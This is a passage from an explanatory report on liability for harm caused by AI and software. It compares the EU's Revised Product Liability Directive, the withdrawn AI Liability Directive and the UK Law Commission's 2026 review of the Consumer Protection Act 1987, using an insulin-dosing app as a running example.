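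The legislators did not put that exception into Article 11. Recital 32 holds manufacturers responsible for products designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour, which gives the patient a good argument, but recitals do not override articles. The defence will rarely protect the maker of a machine-learning system if courts decide that a known general risk is enough to defeat it. If they instead require that someone could have discovered the specific flaw, the defence could be most useful to makers of poorly understood systems.

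Whether a maker can plead that the defect could not have been discovered may also vary by country. Under Article 18, a member state that already excludes this defence can keep doing so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product and show that it is proportionate and in the public interest. It must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could use this route to try to remove the defence for medical AI, but not for all products at once.

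### Should the defence exist?

Supporters of the defence say that insurers cannot price a risk nobody knows about, and that companies will hold back new products, especially medicines and digital technology, if they might have to pay for undiscoverable defects. Critics object that the defence leaves the injured person to bear the cost of harm caused by a technology that the manufacturer profits from.

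Borghetti would abolish the defence that a defect could not have been discovered. On insurance, he replied that no insurer foresees a particular design defect, discoverable or not, because an insurer that did would refuse cover. He also thought undiscoverable defects were too rare to affect premiums much. On innovation, he found little evidence that companies study liability rules before developing a product. He added that governments can shield producers by other means when a product is vital, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines.

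Fairgrieve knew of only one case, in 2021, in which France's highest civil court had let a producer escape liability by pleading that the defect could not have been discovered. He found no sign of significant numbers of such cases elsewhere in the EU. Yet French defendants often plead this defence, which prolongs litigation, and they can use the threat of it to discourage victims from suing. He argues, much as the 2019 report does, that if unpredictability is part of an AI product's nature, the manufacturer should bear the risk.

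The defence almost never succeeds, so it can't be doing much to sustain innovation, and abolishing it would not bring compensation to many more victims. Abolition would mainly make cases shorter and cheaper. But most of the past cases involve medicines and other conventional products. With self-learning systems, manufacturers could argue more plausibly that a defect was undiscoverable, and we can't tell from Borghetti's figures how often courts would agree. For AI, his argument about who should bear the risk therefore seems stronger than his argument from past cases.

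Fairgrieve's writing is mainly a source for others in this debate. Borghetti cites Fairgrieve and Goldberg on the defence's British origin and on how different countries treat it when the defect arose in manufacturing. He also cites a 2020 article by Fairgrieve and three colleagues on liability for medical products in the pandemic. These citations do not show whether Fairgrieve would keep the defence, and no statement from him on that question has been found.

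### The same patient under the AI Liability Directive

Alongside the Revised Directive, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault and not on a contract, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. It would have left national law to define fault and changed only how claimants obtain evidence and prove causation.

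The insulin patient would have had to show that someone was careless, for example that the manufacturer released the update without testing it on people with kidney disease. They could have asked for disclosure to find this out, but according to EU Law Analysis (2023), this right applied only to high-risk AI systems as defined in the AI Act, which would probably include an app recommending insulin doses. If the manufacturer had refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Cristina Frattone notes in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that a claimant could have asked for disclosure even before suing, which the Revised Directive does not provide for.

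Once the patient had established fault, the court could have presumed a causal link, but according to the European Parliament's summary, only between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The court would have presumed that the poor testing led to the excessive dose recommendation, but the patient would still have had to prove that the dose caused the collapse. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

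A further obstacle could have defeated this claim. Frattone points out that a recital suggested the proposal did not cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or a recommendation. The insulin app only recommends a dose, and the patient decides to inject it. The problem would not have arisen with a pump that delivered insulin automatically. Frattone thought courts could have narrowed the exclusion by relying on *Schufa*, a Court of Justice ruling on credit scoring, to hold that a decision is not really human if an AI recommendation has largely shaped it.

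The patient is better off using the Revised Directive against the manufacturer, because it does not require proof of fault. The proposal would have been more useful against other defendants. Suppose the patient's clinic had received a warning about the update and told its patients to keep using the app. The clinic did not make the app, so the patient would normally have to prove that the clinic was careless. Fault-based claims also matter for harms that the Revised Directive leaves out, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss. If the development risks defence succeeds, the patient may still be able to claim that the manufacturer was careless in monitoring the app after release, a duty that Borghetti says many national systems recognise.

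### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

Work on the proposal stopped while the legislators finished the AI Act. The European Parliament's official history of the file, *AI liability directive*, says the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, acknowledged then that it overlapped with the new product liability rules but thought there were enough "loopholes" to justify continuing. The law firm also describes a general lack of interest among EU governments.

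On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach (Euronews, 2025). US vice president JD Vance had just criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris. Frattone thought that American opposition might have influenced the decision but that the proposal's prospects had been poor before the summit.

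Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and asked for its rejection, while its legal affairs committee had planned a vote for January 2026. The Commission withdrew the proposal before that vote. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal withdrawal to a notice in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025, which followed a Commission meeting on 16 July.

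### Should national law deal with these claims?

The law firm Reed Smith argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability* that ordinary civil liability and the Revised Directive should be enough. Kullas and Harta wrote in *AI Liability*, a brief for the German think tank cep, that harmonising rules on evidence and proof would not remove any noticeable distortion of competition. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

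Virkkunen's objection has merit, because the proposal set only minimum standards and did not define fault or duties of care. But fault-based claims already depend on national laws that differ, and withdrawing the proposal leaves those differences in place. Her objection is a better argument for a stronger law than for no law. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament had recommended a directly applicable regulation covering software in general, not just AI.

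Frattone criticised the proposal's vague conditions and gaps, but still concluded on Verfassungsblog that its withdrawal would hurt victims more than businesses. Victims have lost a common right to evidence, while companies would have needed advice on each country's law of fault even if the proposal had passed. As an example of what that loss can mean, she cites a 2014 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that allowed a private company to keep its credit-scoring formula secret. The insulin patient can now get evidence from the manufacturer under the Revised Directive, but in a claim against the clinic they can use only their national courts' procedures.

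## Should the United Kingdom change its own product liability law?

If the insulin patient lives in Liverpool and bought the app there, the Revised Directive does not help them. The EU adopted it in 2024, after the United Kingdom had left, so it does not apply in England, Wales or Scotland. Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs strict product liability there. The Revised Directive still affects British companies that sell in the EU. If a developer in Manchester sells the app in France, a French patient can sue it under the Directive.

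### Northern Ireland follows the EU

A patient in Belfast is in a different position from one in Liverpool because Northern Ireland still follows certain EU laws on goods under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps the Irish land border open. The Framework lists the 1985 Directive among these laws, and a law that replaces a listed one normally applies automatically.

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly had one way to stop the Revised Directive from applying there. If 30 of them, from at least two parties, object to a replacement law, the UK government can block it, provided that the new law differs significantly from the old one and would have a significant and lasting impact on everyday life in Northern Ireland. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) found that the Revised Directive met the first condition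 but not the second, because the committee thought only a negative impact counted. The committee had little evidence, since nobody answered its public survey and the Assembly's research service could not provide the study the committee wanted on costs for British suppliers.

The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2024) confirms that the new rules cover products that reach the Northern Ireland market from 9 December 2026. According to *Product Liability Reform in the UK*, an article by the law firm CMS, Westminster has to write the rules into Northern Ireland law through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation.

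### Why software probably falls outside the 1987 Act

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components and raw materials. Its definition of goods includes substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles, all of which are physical. The definition does not expressly exclude software, but a downloaded program is hard to describe as goods.

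The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) considered the question in July 2026. It is a group of senior judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that strict liability typically applies only where AI is embedded in a tangible product, so pure software and most standalone AI services fall outside it.

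Oddly, the patient in Liverpool can sue a glucose meter's manufacturer without proving fault if the dosing program comes inside the meter, but probably has to prove that somebody was careless if the same program, downloaded to a phone, causes the same injury.

The UKJT saw "no conceptual reason" why the law of negligence could not deal with AI. It thought developers of task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, which would help the insulin patient. Developers of general-purpose models would usually be less exposed to liability when harm comes from an unforeseeable use or one that somebody else failed to test properly. A patient who asked a general chatbot for an insulin dose might therefore have a weaker claim against the developer of the underlying model. The taskforce also thought professionals could be liable for choosing an unsuitable AI tool, or for not using AI where a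 competent colleague would have done.

The UKJT concluded from this that English law does not need a special liability regime for AI. It expects companies to divide most AI risk among themselves by contract. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are badly placed to prevent harm.

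The two bodies were answering different questions. English law may well offer some kind of claim for most AI harms, as the UKJT says. But a negligence claim is of limited use to a patient who cannot afford the experts needed to show what a careful developer would have done, and strict liability was meant to solve that problem.

### How the review began, and Fairgrieve's part in it

The government asked about product liability in August 2023 as part of a wider review of product safety. It wanted examples where technology had made the law unclear or where consumers could not get fair redress. According to the Department for Business and Trade, respondents favoured an update but gave little detail about what should change.

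That November, Fairgrieve's Product Liability Forum held a meeting called "Where now for Product Liability in the UK?" with the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales. The Law Commission announced its review more than a year and a half later, on 30 July 2025 according to RPC's *Product liability and recall*. It then sent out a questionnaire on what the review should cover.

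The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (December 2025) called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The law firm Freshfields took this to mean that the Commission had already decided on reform and was only considering how to do it. The terms of reference give three reasons why AI could make claims difficult. Even experts may be unable to explain an AI system's output. A system's autonomy makes it hard to say what safety people are entitled to expect. And because courts judge a product as it was when the producer supplied it, a defect that develops later may give the victim no claim.

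BIICL's *Reforming UK Product Liability Law* lists another meeting held by the Forum and the Law Commission, on 4 February 2026. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, a Court of Appeal judge, was to chair it. The speakers were Solène Rowan, the Law Commissioner for commercial and common law, and David Roberts, a lawyer on her team. Only Forum members and invited guests could attend, and they had to ask Fairgrieve for a place. Freshfields' *London International Disputes Week* lists Fairgrieve as a speaker on a panel of 4 June 2026, with the barrister Prashant Popat, Laura Farris of the consultancy FGS Global, and Rowan.

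So Fairgrieve helped bring the reformers and the Forum's members together before and during the review. The notices don't include his opinion on how the Act should change, and none has been found elsewhere. The nearest thing is his 2019 article with Rajneri, in which they described as unacceptable the uncertainty over whether the 1985 Directive covered software. Britain still has the same uncertainty, but their article was about EU law.

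### What the Law Commission proposes

The Law Commission published its provisional proposals on 8 October 2026. Many of them resemble the Revised Directive, though not all.

| Issue | Revised Directive | Law Commission's key proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | Products, however supplied | Products, however supplied |
| Social media | No specific rule; "services as such" are excluded | Design components and features of platforms are products |
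| Who else may be liable | Authorised representatives, fulfilment firms and, in some circumstances, online marketplaces | UK authorised representatives, fulfilment firms and online marketplaces |
| Test of defect | Expected safety, with a longer list of circumstances | A "clearer and more structured framework" |
| Difficulty of proof | Five presumptions about defect, causation or both | A presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism for exceptional difficulties |
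| Evidence | A right to ask the court for disclosure | No new right listed |
| Psychological harm | Covered if medically recognised | A new framework for psychiatric harm |
| Lost or corrupted data | Covered, unless used for professional purposes | Covered |
| Defences | Mostly kept, but narrower for software the manufacturer controls | Kept, with updates for digital products |
| Final time limit | 10 years, or 25 for latent injuries | 10 years, or 25 for latent harm |

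In both systems a substantial modification can restart the final time limit. In the British version the producer must have made the modification.

The proposal on social media goes further than the EU's text. Under the Revised Directive, someone who claims that a platform's design injured their child faces a serious obstacle, because they must persuade a court that the feed is a product and not a service. The proposal would remove that obstacle, but they would still have to prove that a particular feature was defective and caused the harm. The harm would often be psychiatric, so many claims would depend on the new framework for compensating it. Because the proposal refers to the platform's design, it would probably not make a platform strictly liable for what its users write.

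The Law Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. Its list of key proposals leaves the details of the mechanism to the consultation paper. The name suggests that the claimant and the producer would each bear part of the loss when nobody can establish what happened, but this could be done in more than one way.

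One possible model is proportionate damages, which depend on how likely it is that the defect caused the injury. English courts normally decide causation on the balance of probabilities. If the patient's injury is worth £100,000 and the court thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a defect in the app caused it, the patient gets nothing, and at 60 per cent they get the full amount. With proportionate damages, they would get £40,000 and £60,000 respectively. The House of Lords did something similar in *Barker v Corus* (2006), when it held employers who had exposed workers to asbestos liable only for their share of the risk. Within months, Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma, the cancer in that case, so that victims could recover in full from any one employer.

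Proportionate damages would suit an AI system whose output nobody can explain, because the court would not have to pretend to be certain. The EU's presumptions are all or nothing, so a manufacturer that cannot rebut them pays in full. Some claimants would therefore do worse under proportionate damages than under the Revised Directive, while others, who could not show that a defect was likely, would do better. Cases might also be harder to settle if the parties had to argue about percentages.

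The decision to keep the existing defences matters because the 1987 Act has its own version of the development risks defence, which depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". That sounds more lenient than the EU test, which is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible. The European Commission challenged the British wording in the Court of Justice in the 1990s and lost, because it had not shown that British courts would interpret the Act differently from the 1985 Directive. British courts have no duty to interpret the Act in line with the Revised Directive. If Parliament keeps the wording, a developer could have a better chance of successfully arguing that nobody in the industry would have found the flaw.

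The Law Commission will also have to decide what "updates" to the defences means. According to Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU*, courts currently judge software as it was at the time of supply and without hindsight. If that rule stayed, the insulin app's maker could again rely on the app having been safe when the patient downloaded it. The terms of reference identify this difficulty, so the Law Commission will probably address it.

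### Should British law match the EU's?

CMS says one argument for alignment is that similar rules would avoid friction in trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The firm also reports worries that some businesses might find it riskier to supply Northern Ireland, or raise prices there to cover insurance. Exporters to the EU face the same issue.

But a company can sell the same app in two markets with different liability rules, although it may face different claims when something goes wrong. Different technical standards might require it to make two versions. The Department for Business and Trade said that the Revised Directive sets no rules about which products companies may sell. It expected no substantial financial implications and saw no evidence that consumers in Northern Ireland would have less choice. Alignment would have the modest benefit of saving companies some money on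 legal advice and insurance.

Equal protection is a better reason for changing the law. It is hard to explain why a patient in Belfast can sue without proving fault when the patient in Liverpool, in the same country and with the same app, cannot. Northern Ireland has to follow the EU's version, so the UK can have a single rule only if Great Britain adopts something close to it. The government has said it will consider a UK-wide update. The Law Commission's proposal on social media could reverse the inequality by giving users in Liverpool a clearer claim over a platform's design than users in Belfast.

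The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured people, wants stronger rights for claimants, whether or not they match the EU's. It considers the present position "too favourable for businesses and manufacturers". The Law Commission has also heard that claims under the Act can be difficult to win, and says the few reported cases suggest significant obstacles to proving defect and causation.

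The main argument for diverging from EU law is cost. CMS reports that observers widely expect the Revised Directive to bring more claims and higher insurance costs, which consumers would probably end up paying, and it urges the government to ask whether the EU's law is the best-balanced choice. The review's terms of reference also list promoting innovation as a consideration. Parliament could treat downloaded software as a product without adopting the EU's other changes, such as adding five presumptions or extending the time limit to 25 years.

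CMS suggests that the government could wait to see how the new rules work in the EU and Northern Ireland during 2027. The government would learn something about insurance premiums, but very little about how judges apply the presumptions. That evidence might take many years to appear, because someone must first buy a product, suffer an injury, sue and reach a judgment.

Britain also has less need to copy the EU's right to disclosure, because parties to a civil claim in England often have to disclose documents that damage their own case, and a court can sometimes order this before the claim begins. The EU right matters more in countries where claimants have had little access to the other side's documents. This may be why the Law Commission's list contains no equivalent. The patient would still need an expert to make sense of the documents, so there is still a case for some kind of presumption.

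The argument for covering standalone software is much stronger than the argument for copying the EU's rules of proof. Few people would defend a law under which liability for a faulty program depends on whether it arrived inside a meter or over the internet. It is harder to decide how much the law should help claimants with evidence, and different British rules might be reasonable if they worked for people who cannot afford lengthy litigation.

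### When the law could change

The Law Commission is taking responses until 14 January 2027 and expects to publish its final report in late 2027. It can only recommend changes. The Department for Business and Trade has said that updating the regime in Great Britain requires primary legislation, so ministers would have to accept the recommendations and find time for a bill in Parliament. The Act also applies in Scotland, which is outside the Law Commission's remit, but the Commission plans to consult people there and in Northern Ireland.

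The government also promised in the Budget of 28 October 2026 to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", as Martin reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026). The consultation will build on the Law Commission's review. The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document and does not specify whether victims could sue software companies or whether the companies would have new statutory duties. It follows the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Consumer product liability would not cover most losses of that kind even if the law treated software as a product, because it compensates people for injuries and damage to their property, not businesses for lost production.
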